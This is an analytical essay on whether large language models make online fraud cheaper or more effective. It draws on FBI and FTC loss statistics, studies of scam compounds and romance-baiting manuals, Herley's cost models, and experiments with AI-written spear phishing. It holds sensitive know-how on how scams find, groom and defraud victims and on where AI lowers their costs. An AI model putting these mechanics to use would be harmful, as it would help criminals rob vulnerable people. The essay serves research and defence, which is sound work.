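# Does AI make fraud more effective or merely cheaper?

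## What do "cheaper" and "more effective" mean for a scam?

Online fraud is the use of the internet, phones or messaging apps to deceive people into handing over money, or the passwords that give access to it. People reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, about 85% of it to fraud, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Scam operations, which are organised groups with staff, scripts and suppliers, commit much of this fraud.

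Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on text, that can write messages and hold conversations. They are clearly useful to scam operations, which do a lot of both, but their effect on victims is disputed. The merely-cheaper view is that scammers had mass messaging, call centres and rehearsed scripts long before LLMs, and that AI only lowers the cost of what they were already doing. Critics answer that low cost changes how much fraud there is, and that AI may also deceive people better than human scammers do.

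"Cheaper" and "more effective" are claims about different parts of a scam, and both can be true at once.

### From first contact to stolen money

Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, more than to any other internet crime. According to the FBI, the scammers usually find people and contact them by text message, social media, adverts or dating apps, then quickly move the chat to a messaging platform. There they win the target's trust, often by adding them to a group of supposed industry insiders who give trading tips. The victim sends cryptocurrency in instalments to a fake trading platform, sees fake profits on the screen and is offered loans to put in more. Anyone who tries to withdraw the money has to pay "taxes" and fees first, and then the scammers vanish. They still have to cash out by moving the stolen money through accounts or cryptocurrency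 until they can spend it.

That makes five steps: finding targets, making first contact, winning trust, getting payment and cashing out. Other accounts divide the sequence differently. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), which draws on British fraud law and past cases, has separate stages for researching targets, faking identities and evading detection. But the order is nearly the same across cover stories. In the job scams that *Anansi* (2026) traces, the first message offers well-paid remote work. A fake recruiter and then a "trainer" win the target's confidence, and the scammers return small deposits with a profit until the victim makes a large one.

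Most of the labour in romance-baiting goes into talking to victims. In this scam, also called pig butchering, the scammer builds trust over weeks of chat and then steers the victim to a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building. The other 13% managed the operation, laundered the money, ran the technology and took over each victim when it was time to extract payment. The chat workers also screened victims by asking early about job, family and investment experience, and they dropped people who had little money or kept having doubts.

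Besides romance-baiting, four types of scam matter for the debate about AI. In phishing, a criminal sends an unsolicited message that appears to come from a legitimate sender, in order to get a click, a password or a payment. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. Investment fraud uses false information to persuade people to invest, usually by promising high returns at little risk. In an impersonation scam, the criminal poses as someone the target trusts or obeys, such as a government official, a bank or a relative. Business email compromise tricks a firm that regularly makes wire transfers into sending one to the criminal, typically through a hijacked or imitated email account.

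These types differ enormously in what they cost a victim. The last column divides the FBI's reported losses for 2025 by its complaints:

| FBI category | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | about $1,100 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | about $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | about $123,000 |
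| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | about $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | about $24,600 |

The FBI's categories are rough because it files each complaint under a single type, so a romance-baiting case can be counted under either investment or romance. Many people who report a phishing email have presumably lost nothing, which lowers the average loss for phishing.

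### The arithmetic of a scam

A scam operation's profit depends on six quantities:

profit = N(p × L × k − c) − F

N is the number of people the scammers approach. The success rate, p, is the share of those people who pay, and L is the average amount each payer loses. The scammers keep only a share of that loss, k, because launderers and other helpers take a cut. The cost per target, c, covers labour, tools and fees. The fixed cost, F, covers things like premises, training and a fake trading site, and stays the same however many people they approach. One trafficking victim had heard that a copied site costs a little over $200, so parts of F can be very small. Each person approached brings in p × L × k on average and costs c.

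For the victims the sum is shorter:

victims' total loss = N × p × L

Neither c nor F appears in it. If AI halves the cost of a scam and nothing else changes, criminals make more profit but the public loses the same amount.

The success rate p depends on several steps. Suppose one person in ten replies to the opening message, one in ten of those comes to trust the scammer, and one in ten of those pays. Then p is one in a thousand. Doubling the number of replies doubles p only if the extra people who reply are as easy to win over as the others, and they may well be harder. Many experiments measure an early step, such as the click rate (the share of recipients who click the link in a phishing email), so a gain they find may not carry through to p. An operation can also do very well with a very low p if it drops unpromising people after two messages, because it puts almost no effort into them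 and saves its effort for people with a lot to lose.

People often conflate four claims about AI's effect on fraud. AI could make a scam cheaper by lowering c or F, make it more effective by raising p or L, or increase the number of attempts, N. It could also make possible a fraud that nobody could commit before, which would have no old success rate to compare with. Each claim needs its own evidence. A price comparison between AI and human labour bears on c, and an experiment on click rates bears on p. A national total of fraud losses reflects N, p and L multiplied together, so it cannot by itself show which of them changed.

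*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) makes similar distinctions. It estimates the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. It calls a rise in the number of attacks "volume uplift", a rise in the chance of success "efficacy uplift", and a move to larger, richer victims "target uplift". The model has no term for cost because it measures harm, and a lower cost does harm only by drawing in more attackers or more attempts. To divide a rise in damage among the factors, the model credits each in proportion to the logarithm of its increase. If AI doubled the number of attacks and raised the chance of success by half, losses would triple, and the additional attacks would account for 63% of the rise. No single factor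 dominated across the paper's nine scenarios. However, most of the estimates came from LLMs playing the part of experts, and Murray and colleagues treat the figures as illustrative.

### The same profit, a different harm

An example with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters. A scam operation approaches 100,000 people. One in a thousand pays (p = 0.1%), each victim loses $2,000, and the criminals keep half. Each approach costs $0.60, and fixed costs are $20,000. Suppose the operation then adopts AI, which has one of three effects.

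| | People approached | Victims | Criminals' profit | Victims' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100,000 | 100 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost per target falls to $0.40 | 100,000 | 100 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Success rate rises to 0.12% | 100,000 | 120 | $40,000 | $240,000 |
| Cost falls to $0.40 and the operation approaches more people | 120,000 | 120 | $52,000 | $240,000 |

The criminals gain an extra $20,000 from either the cost cut or the higher success rate. The cost cut doesn't add to the public's losses, but the higher success rate adds $40,000, because the criminals keep only half of what they steal.

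The last row shows that "merely cheaper" fraud can still do more harm. A 20% rise in the number of people approached does victims as much damage as a 20% rise in the success rate, even though no message has become more convincing. A real operation would expand like this only if lower costs made more people worth approaching.

### Cheaper or better than what?

Saying that AI lowers the cost of a scam or raises its effectiveness requires a baseline. Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what existing tools allow. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with absolute risk, the total amount. AI's ability to write a good scam email is little evidence of marginal risk if people could already write one.

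Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a checklist. They wrote it for AI models that anyone can download, but it also applies to scams. An analyst should name the threat, establish how much of it already existed and which defences were in place, show what the new technology adds, assess how easily defences could adapt, and state the assumptions. Using this checklist, they found that an earlier study of AI spear phishing described the threat clearly but did not analyse how well the filters built into email services already stop such messages. The omission matters because filters can block a scam email before it reaches its target, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

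Even with defences counted, the answer depends on the baseline. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent 101 volunteers one of four kinds of email. Ordinary scam emails got 12% of their recipients to click, emails by human experts 54%, fully automated AI emails 54%, and AI emails that a person had checked 56%. Measured by clicks, the fully automated emails were four and a half times as effective as the ordinary ones, but no more effective than the experts' emails. Compared with the experts, the AI's only gain was in cost. Researching a target and writing a personal email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the AI did both for roughly four cents.

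The same study estimates profits using a model close to the identity above, in which the success rate is the click rate times the share of clicks that lead to a payment. At Russian wages and a mid-range guess for that share, expert phishing loses $2 an hour and AI phishing earns about $95. The click rates match, so nearly all of the difference comes from cost. Building the AI tool adds a fixed cost of around $16,000, which the attacker recovers after about 10,000 emails. The dollar figures are much less certain than the click rates, because nobody in the experiment paid anything and the guess for payments comes from legitimate marketing.

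The answer differs again when AI is compared with an existing call centre. Many romance-baiting operations work from scam compounds, guarded sites, often in Southeast Asia, where large numbers of workers, many of them trafficked, run online scams. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this forced labour still cost less than paying for AI. Yet when 22 volunteers chatted for a week with one human and one AI partner, both posing as new friends, 46% installed a harmless app at the AI's request and 18% did so at the human's. The humans were university staff with six hours of training, so they may well be less persuasive than practised scammers. Taken at face value, these findings mean that AI cost more than compound labour and was more persuasive, the opposite of the merely-cheaper view. The cost comparison rests on interviews that ended in 2025, and AI prices may have fallen enough since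 then to reverse it.

Each of these baselines is valid. An amateur who used to send clumsy mass emails and now writes good ones with AI has become more effective, and recipients are worse off. A skilled fraudster who hands the writing to an AI has mostly saved time. AI's overall effect on fraud therefore depends partly on who adopts it.

The date of the baseline also matters. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers compare each new model only with the AI already available, every release can look safe while the total risk keeps growing. If five successive models each raised a scam's success rate by a tenth, together they would raise it by 61%. The dispute over fraud needs a baseline of scams run without LLMs, since on the merely-cheaper view AI has left those scams essentially unchanged.

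There are three positions to test against the evidence. On the merely-cheaper view, AI lowers c and F, leaves N, p and L roughly unchanged, and creates no new kind of fraud. On the cheaper-and-therefore-larger view, AI may be no more convincing than a human scammer, but lower costs raise N and victims' losses with it. On the more-persuasive view, AI raises p or L above what capable human scammers achieve, so victims would lose more even if the number of attempts stayed the same.

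## Which ways of reaching and persuading people did scammers already use?

The merely-cheaper view depends on how well scammers were doing before LLMs. If they could already reach nearly everyone and already knew how to win people's trust, AI would have little to improve except their costs. At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. Scammers already reach most people, through adverts, social media, phone calls, texts and email.
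2. They already aim at the people most likely to respond.
3. They already use psychological methods that work and that are much older than LLMs.
4. They can already buy whatever they lack, such as fake identities, websites and scripts.
5. So AI has little left to add except savings.

There is good evidence for all four premises, but the conclusion is less well supported, because scammers can use a method heavily and still have a lot of room to use it more or use it better.

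### Who makes the argument

Few people, if any, defend all five steps. The method comes from the checklist in Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 paper on open models. They also complained that the spear-phishing study they reviewed had left its assumptions unexamined, including whether scam messages were already cheap to write without AI. They went further on disinformation, arguing that distributing false content, which means keeping up fake accounts and dodging moderators, probably costs more than writing it. If scams are similar, an AI that writes for free saves only the smaller part of the cost. But Kapoor and colleagues were calling for evidence, and did not conclude that AI leaves fraud unchanged. They judged six of the seven misuse studies they reviewed to be incomplete, and added that this didn't make those studies wrong.

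Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists who worked on that paper, have applied the idea to phishing. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they write that phishing emails are "just regular emails" and that the harmful part is the linked web page or the attachment. Their own small tests found that LLMs could write persuasive emails tailored to a particular person. But they argue that a well-written email still has to get past email scanners and blacklists of web addresses, which companies have been improving for about two decades. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training to these defenses.

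This claim is about defences, and it doesn't rule out AI doing harm. In a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can skip the slow organisational changes that delay AI's effects on the rest of the economy. They think the harm depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how much society invests in defence.

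*Is AI Really Supercharging the Fraud Economy?* (Allen, 2023) described what fraudsters were telling each other on the dark web and in Telegram channels. Many thought their existing methods worked well enough that they had no pressing reason to take up advanced AI such as personalised fake videos. In one of these methods, the scammer makes a panicked phone call, pretending to be a cousin in trouble. The caller only needs to be about the right age and sex, blame a bad line and switch quickly to text messages. However, Allen also wrote that AI was removing the spelling mistakes that used to give scams away. The article was sponsored and dates from the first year after ChatGPT's release, so it is best read as a record of how things looked then.

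### Scam adverts are cheap and reach billions

Fraudsters took up the telegraph, email, text messages and social networks soon after each appeared (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, *Victim as a Service*, 2025). Each is a persuasion channel, a way of reaching and influencing a target.

Scams that begin on social media now account for the largest reported losses, by a wide margin. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, records how scammers first reached the people who report them. According to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), in the 2025 reports that involved a loss, 31% of scams began on a website or app, 28% on social media, 11% by phone call, 10% by email and 7% by text. People reported losing far more to scams that began on Facebook alone than to scams that began by text or by email.

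| Year | Reported US losses to scams that began on social media | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $261 million | |
| 2021 | $789 million | +202% |
| 2022 | $1.2 billion | about +52% |
| 2023 | $1.5 billion | about +25% |
| 2024 | $1.9 billion | about +27% |
| 2025 | $2.1 billion | about +11% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Losses had already more than quadrupled by then, and they grew by about 75% over the next three years. So the fastest growth came before most criminals could use a good LLM. That supports the first premise, although it doesn't show that AI played no part in the later rise. The 2025 figure is a little low because the FTC stopped collecting reports during that year's government shutdown. All the figures leave out most victims. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to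 a government body or the Better Business Bureau.

In November 2025, the Reuters reporter Horwitz described internal documents on scam adverts at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta estimated in December 2024 that it was showing its users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, meaning adverts with clear signs of fraud. It earned about $7 billion a year from them. It also projected that adverts for scams and banned goods together would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. There were also about 22 billion scam attempts a day that nobody had paid Meta to show, such as ordinary posts and messages, according to *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits* (2025).

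Dividing the $7 billion by a year's worth of those adverts gives a price of about $1.30 per thousand showings. That is already very cheap, and an LLM can't lower the price much, because the scammer is paying for space on a screen. AI can save money on making the advert and on talking to the people who respond.

Weak enforcement let scammers keep advertising on Meta's platforms. Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud, Fortune (2025) reported from the Reuters documents, and advertisers below that threshold could often keep running adverts, sometimes at higher prices. The company would give up at most 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million, to crack down on suspicious advertisers. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023, more than double the share of all other social platforms combined,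 according to PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads*.

Scam adverts have remained a problem despite the publicity. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission said it believed Meta had broken EU law by repeatedly failing to protect users from scam adverts, which had been seen billions of times in the EU. This finding is preliminary, and Meta can still contest it (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*).

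### Platforms do much of the targeting

The FTC notes that scammers use the same tools as ordinary businesses to target social media adverts by age, interests or shopping habits. Meta's personalisation system also selects adverts to match people's interests, so someone who clicks on a scam advert is likely to see more of them. Even before LLMs were in wide use, the platform was in effect automatically finding the people most likely to respond to scams.

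Scammers who work by direct message choose their targets in other ways. Some buy lists of potential victims from data brokers, and others search social media and dating apps. People who lost money to romance scams told the FTC that the scammer had often tailored a persona to their profile. The opening message also filters targets. Replying to a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number takes little effort, and Spokoyny and colleagues suggest that the people who reply are probably more vulnerable than average.

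Once a conversation starts, scammers can learn about a target by asking questions. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026) examines manuals that train people to run romance-baiting scams. Nearly all the manuals that covered the whole scam instructed the reader to find out a target's age, occupation, marital status, home ownership and vehicles. Most of these details are clues to how much money the person has.

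Scammers already target people well, but at two scales. They use advertising tools to pick out groups, and everyone in a group sees much the same advert. They consider one person's life only after that person has replied and a worker has decided to spend time on them.

### The psychological methods are old

The best-known list of scammers' methods predates LLMs by more than a decade. Frank Stajano, a computer security researcher, and Paul Wilson, a magician and expert on cons, published *Understanding Scam Victims* in 2011. They derived seven principles from the many scams that Wilson and colleagues had recreated on unsuspecting members of the public for the BBC series *The Real Hustle*. Scammers distract people, hurry them, exploit their obedience to authority, and surround them with others who seem to be taking the same risk. They take advantage of people's kindness and their needs and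 desires. They also draw victims into something slightly dishonest, so that the victims are reluctant to go to the police.

More recent research on romance-baiting has found that scammers use many of the same methods but rely more on affection. Asyalı and colleagues collected 42 manuals, mostly in Chinese, from public Telegram channels and analysed 26 of them, stopping when further manuals added nothing new. Some were three pages long and others more than 200. In most of the manuals, the victim is a "client" and the scammer is a salesperson.

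The manuals divide the scam into three stages, which translate as hunting, raising and killing. Workers first learn to "package" themselves as rich but modest, devoted to their family and generous to charity. The persona can be unmarried, divorced or widowed, depending on the target's age and situation. In the middle stage, workers gradually share invented secrets, remember birthdays and talk about a future together. They bring in the investment only after this, praising the target's judgement and hinting that inside information won't last.

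Asyalı and colleagues matched these instructions to seven theories from psychology and communication research. These include social penetration theory, which holds that people grow close by gradually revealing more about themselves, and Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from security through belonging to self-fulfilment. The matches are the researchers' interpretation. They narrowed down 38 candidate theories by discussion, and nothing suggests that the people who wrote the manuals had read any of them. The manuals record what managers want workers to do, which may differ from what works on victims.

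Victims' accounts match the manuals fairly closely. People who reported investment scams to the FTC described friendly advisers and invented success stories. Some had withdrawn a small sum early on, which persuaded them to put in more.

To watch scammers' methods in live use, Spokoyny and colleagues set up profiles for 37 invented people on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky and waited for strangers to write to them. In seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact. An LLM played the victim in conversations with 568 of these accounts, under human supervision. The conversations the researchers analysed averaged 44 messages over about eight days, and the longest lasted 46 days. They also used an LLM to label how the scammers tried to build trust.

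Six of the nine labels are principles that the psychologist Robert Cialdini set out in the 1980s, in a book about how salespeople, fundraisers and others get people to say yes:

| Way of building trust | Conversations in which Spokoyny and colleagues found it | Earlier statement |
|---|---|---|
| Liking and affinity | 95.7% | Cialdini |
| Common ground and shared identity | 78.5% | Cialdini, as a cause of liking |
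| Appeals to trust and kindness | 68.0% | |
| Technical or contextual details that seem legitimate | 38.1% | |
| Authority | 12.9% | Cialdini; Stajano and Wilson |
| Commitment (small steps that lead to larger ones) | 11.5% | Cialdini |
| Reciprocity (favours that invite a return) | 7.7% | Cialdini |
| Scarcity and urgency | 6.7% | Cialdini; Stajano and Wilson |
| Social proof (other people are doing it) | 2.3% | Cialdini; Stajano and Wilson |

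The low figures for authority and urgency partly reflect the study's design. The researchers deliberately left out scams that make their demand at once, such as fake tax debts, and many conversations stopped before any demand for money. The table therefore describes the friendly early part of a slow scam.

Since the conversations date from 2025, some of the scammers were probably using LLMs themselves. One pasted in a request for an AI to improve a sentence, apparently by mistake. The study alone therefore can't show that the methods predate LLMs, but the history of fraud does. Asyalı and colleagues trace romance-baiting to three earlier kinds of scam. "Nigerian" advance-fee emails relied on urgency, authority and sudden wealth, romance scammers staged a slow exchange of confidences, and investment fraudsters imitated financial professionals. Criminals in China had combined these methods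 by 2016 at the latest, and after 2018 they began using the combined scam in Western countries, years before ChatGPT.

### Scammers can buy or train what they lack

Scam compounds can give new workers scripts and training, so the workers don't need to be charming. A Malaysian trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that workers in Myanmar copied and pasted from written dialogues. They also had extensive training in how to give a target "emotional value", and some instruction in personality types. A survivor from the same town had played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry. The managers chose that industry because most men wouldn't ask much about it and because it made the character look financially independent.

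The compounds have personnel departments, formal training and strict quotas. Managers threaten workers who miss their targets and keep them in debt with inflated charges, which for one man included a fee for breathing the sea air. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, where managers often buy protection from local officials.

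Scammers can buy much of the rest. The identity documents for setting up a social media or dating profile cost $70 to $100. A copied investment site costs about $200 and comes in versions for laptops, tablets and phones. When a target asks for a video call, some operations have a person briefly pose as the persona. Smaller criminals also have suppliers. Allen saw step-by-step guides to defrauding particular companies on sale for as little as $50, and automated calling services that fraudsters could rent by the day.

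This also happens outside Southeast Asia. In October 2026, Meta and 14 other technology companies joined law enforcement from ten countries to disrupt scam networks in West Africa. In *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026), Meta called it the largest operation of its kind to date.

Established scam operations already had scripts and people to deliver them, and they could get more of both. The view that AI merely makes fraud cheaper is probably most accurate for these operations.

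### Heavy use is not saturation

The same argument would have failed in 2020, when scammers were already using social media heavily but had not exhausted it. They already bought adverts there, and their psychological methods were decades old, yet reported losses rose eightfold in the next five years. Some of that rise may reflect people spending more time online during the pandemic or being more willing to report losses.

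Romance-baiting raises the same problem for the premise about psychology. Its components were all old, but Asyalı and colleagues regard the combination as a qualitative change, because the scammer acts as both partner and financial mentor every day for weeks. According to Spokoyny and colleagues, quick scams usually take less than $2,000 from each victim, while romance-baiting can take tens or hundreds of thousands. The average loss can therefore multiply without any new techniques. It depends on how well scammers apply the techniques they have, to whom and for how long, and AI could change all three.

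Narayanan and Kapoor's point about defences also applies to less of the problem than it seems to. Filters protect email, but only 10% of the FTC's loss reports involved scams that began there, though the filters may be one reason the share is so small. In the conversations that Spokoyny and colleagues recorded, 63% of the scammers asked to move to another app, usually WhatsApp. Only 9% of the conversations contained a web address. A defence that ignores a message's wording and checks its links against a blacklist therefore does little against a scam that consists mostly of friendly talk.

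Before LLMs, three groups of people were getting less than a scammer's best effort.

Some scammers did not speak their targets' language. They had translation software, but stilted messages made it harder to start a romance scam. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers now use LLMs to write fluently to targets in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Before LLMs, scammers often approached speakers of these languages clumsily or not at all. Nobody seems to have counted how many additional victims this change has produced.

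A larger group of targets had too little money to justify individual attention at the start. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, tailored emails drew four and a half times as many clicks as ordinary ones, but each took 34 minutes to produce by hand. At an invented wage of $3 an hour, that costs $1.70. Suppose one in a thousand people who receive an ordinary email pays $300, and the criminals keep half. Each ordinary email brings in 15 cents on average. Even if payments rose as much as clicks did, a tailored email would bring in only about 68 cents, far less than the $1.70 it cost, so a sensible scammer would send everyone the ordinary version.

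At about four cents per email, the AI-tailored version becomes the better choice for the scammer, and switching to it raises the success rate from one in a thousand to four or five in a thousand. A skilled person could have written emails just as good, but AI makes it affordable to send them to people who used to get worse ones, and those people are now more likely to be robbed. This is the main weakness in the argument that AI merely makes fraud cheaper, because here the lower cost raises the success rate. The size of the effect is uncertain, since people who click don't necessarily pay.

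Scammers also tailored some messages by hand, though not always well. One scammer wrote to an invented baseball fan from Baltimore and kept mentioning the Ravens, an American football team.

The last group is people who reply slowly, have doubts or never quite warm to the stranger. The compounds drop them early because a worker has to put in a lot of time before knowing whether a target will pay. In Spokoyny and colleagues' data, scammers who brought up cryptocurrency addresses or payment services typically did so only after about 70 messages or more. The scammers also tried not to waste their time. In a fifth of the conversations they asked for a selfie, often to check that the target was real, and some Nigerian scammers used a code word early in the chat to avoid working on one another.

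Scammers using an LLM could keep messaging doubtful people for much longer. The LLM that played the victims sent more than 10,000 messages in seven weeks and cost about $2 a day at its busiest, or roughly a cent per message at most, not counting the cost of the people who supervised it. A scam operation with costs like that would have little reason to give up on anyone who was still replying. It is hard to say how much money it would make from them, because the compounds always dropped doubtful people and so never learned whether more messages would persuade them. They may go on doubting.

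## If scams become cheaper to run, does the amount of fraud grow?

Lower costs probably increase fraud that depends on long conversations, because the cost of talking to people has kept scammers from targeting most potential victims. The effect on mass phishing is less clear. An extra phishing email already costs almost nothing, and there is a serious argument that making phishing easier leads to more attempts but less money stolen.

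### Scammers run out of time before they run out of replies

The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan argued in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023) that scammers already get enough replies but lack the time to persuade the people who reply to send money. In romance-baiting, this can take weeks or months for a single victim. They therefore thought that a common experiment among computer science students in early 2023, testing whether people clicked on ChatGPT's phishing emails more than on ordinary spam, missed the real danger. Their argument fits the Myanmar operation that Gressel and colleagues described, where most of the staff spent their time talking to victims.

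An LLM could take over the work of replying to targets. Its tendency to make things up confidently is a defect in most jobs, but it is useful to a scammer who has to answer whatever the target writes next. Schneier and Raghavan expected a single scammer with a laptop to run hundreds or thousands of scams at once, in any language. They also expected new kinds of victims, because far more people will believe a subtle and flexible scammer than a story about a Nigerian king who wants to give them a billion dollars.

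The second of these predictions is partly about persuasion, but if labour is what limits fraud, a cheap AI that is only passably convincing is enough to increase it. The article was a forecast and offered no data. It also predicted that defences would eventually catch up.

### Why an absurd email saves work

The Nigerian king comes from a puzzle that Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had taken up a decade earlier. He asked why scammers say they are from Nigeria when they could surely claim to live somewhere less suspicious. On one website that collected scam emails, 51% of the messages mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned another West African country. By then, Google was suggesting "Nigerian scam" to people who typed "Nigeria".

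*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains the practice by the cost of labour. Sending the email is almost free, but each reply starts a long correspondence. The people who waste the most labour are those who write back for a while and then realise it is a scam. A ridiculous opening puts most of them off. A more believable email would bring in more replies and more people who eventually paid, but the scammer would waste so much time on the others that profit would fall.

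In Herley's model, some people are "viable", meaning that they will pay if the scammer works on them. Working on anyone costs C. A viable person yields a net gain of G, and anyone else yields nothing, so the scammer loses C. The scammer can't see who is viable but has some clues, x, such as where a person lives or how they reply. Working on that person makes sense only if

P(viable | x) × G > P(not viable | x) × C

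or, rearranged,

P(viable | x) > C / (G + C).

Since G is the gain after costs, G + C is the amount a victim brings in, so the condition is the same as p × L × k > c in the arithmetic of a scam. A scammer with no clues about who is viable has to apply it to the whole population. If 1% of people are viable, the scammer must gain more than 99 times as much from each success as each failure costs.

Herley mostly examined what happens when victims become rarer, but his equations also show what happens when conversation becomes cheaper. In one of his examples, 1% of the population is viable and a success gains nine times the cost of a failure. Given one viable and one non-viable person, the scammer can use the available clues to pick out the viable one 90% of the time. The left-hand column below shows the most profitable policy for a million people. The right-hand column shows the most profitable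 policy when the cost of working on a person falls by 90% and everything else stays the same.

| Per million people | Cost of $10 per person | Cost of $1 per person |
|---|---|---|
| People the scammer works on | 16,300 | 188,400 |
| Victims | 3,400 | 8,200 |
| Share of those people who pay | 21% | 4.3% |
| Viable people who escape | 66% | 18% |

When each conversation costs the scammer $10, two-thirds of the people who would have paid are safe because they don't look promising enough to pursue. At $1, most of them become targets. The scammer can also afford a more believable opening, since a wasted conversation now costs little. Romance-baiting scams may already open with wrong-number texts and friendly greetings for this reason, because they take so much from each victim that even a high cost per conversation is small by comparison.

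Lower costs also help small criminals get started, because a run of bad luck is less likely to bankrupt them. Herley calculates that if each attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, a scammer with $10,000 has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At $2 an attempt, the same budget pays for 5,000 attempts and the risk falls below 1%.

### Why tailored attacks used to lose to mass ones

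Herley (2010) had already made a related argument about personalised attacks in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, which distinguished scalable attacks from non-scalable ones. The cost of a scalable attack, such as spam, barely rises with the number of people it reaches. The cost of a non-scalable attack doubles when the number of targets doubles, because each target takes some effort.

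One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If that just covered its costs, an attacker who spent an hour on each target, valued at the American minimum wage, could have reached 386 people for the same money. To match the spammer while taking the same amount from each victim, that attacker would need a success rate about 900,000 times as high. Personalisation helps, but far less than that. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and targeted ones 72%, a 4.5-fold improvement. The same improvement would have justified spending at most about $0.00002 more on each email in the spam campaign.

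So individual effort made sense only against people whom an attacker could see were unusually wealthy. By Herley's figures, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, because a few very rich people pull the average up. The rest were hardly worth an hour of an attacker's time. "Most users never see most attacks," Herley told a workshop, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010). In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley note that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

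Many scams combine mass attacks with manual ones. Herley (2016) pointed out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that the Nigerian scam begins as mass email and then turns into manual work on each person who replies. Herley considered cost the main limit on attackers, and AI lowers the cost of that manual work.

Even with AI, tailoring emails is too expensive for some scams. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* puts the cost of personalising an email with an LLM at about $0.03. That is 1,500 times the ceiling Herley calculated for the spam campaign, so those spammers would have lost money even with AI tailoring. For a 4.5-fold improvement to cover that cost, the ordinary version of the email has to earn nearly one cent on average, and the spammers' emails earned less than a thousandth of a cent. If a person spends an hour tailoring each email at the minimum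 wage, the ordinary version has to earn about $2. AI therefore makes tailoring worthwhile for scams that earn between about one cent and $2 per ordinary email.

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to hacking. Attackers have had to choose between pursuing a few valuable targets and launching one crude attack on millions of people. Carlini and colleagues argue that LLMs will soon let attackers tailor attacks to each user and look for easy-to-find flaws in thousands of little-used programs instead of one hard-to-find flaw in a popular program.

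### More victims at a lower success rate

An example with invented numbers shows how lower costs can increase fraud. Suppose each victim loses $2,000 and the criminals keep half. One group of possible targets has 10,000 people, of whom one in a hundred will pay, so approaching someone in it brings in $10 on average. A second, more cautious group has 200,000 people, of whom one in a thousand will pay, so approaching someone in it brings in $1 on average. If a worker's time costs $5 per target, only the first group is worth approaching, but if the cost falls to $0.50, the second group becomes worth approaching too.

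| | Cost per target of $5 | Cost per target of $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| People approached | 10,000 | 210,000 |
| Victims | 100 | 300 |
| Average success rate | 1% | 0.14% |
| Victims' total loss | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Criminals' profit before fixed costs | $50,000 | $195,000 |

Losses triple, although the average success rate falls by 86%. Each group is exactly as easy to rob as before, but anyone who judged AI by the success rate alone would conclude that the scam had become much less effective.

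Fraud could grow even if the AI were worse than a human at persuading people. Suppose the operation keeps its workers on the first group and gives the second to an AI that persuades only 0.06% of people. Each attempt by the AI still brings in 60 cents on average and costs 50, and the operation gains 120 victims whom it used to ignore.

How much fraud grows depends on how many people are worth targeting only at the lower cost. If the second group had 5,000 people instead of 200,000, the lower cost would add five victims. Nobody knows how large this group is for real scams, so the example shows that fraud can grow a lot when it merely becomes cheaper, but not that it has.

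### The argument that easier fraud steals less

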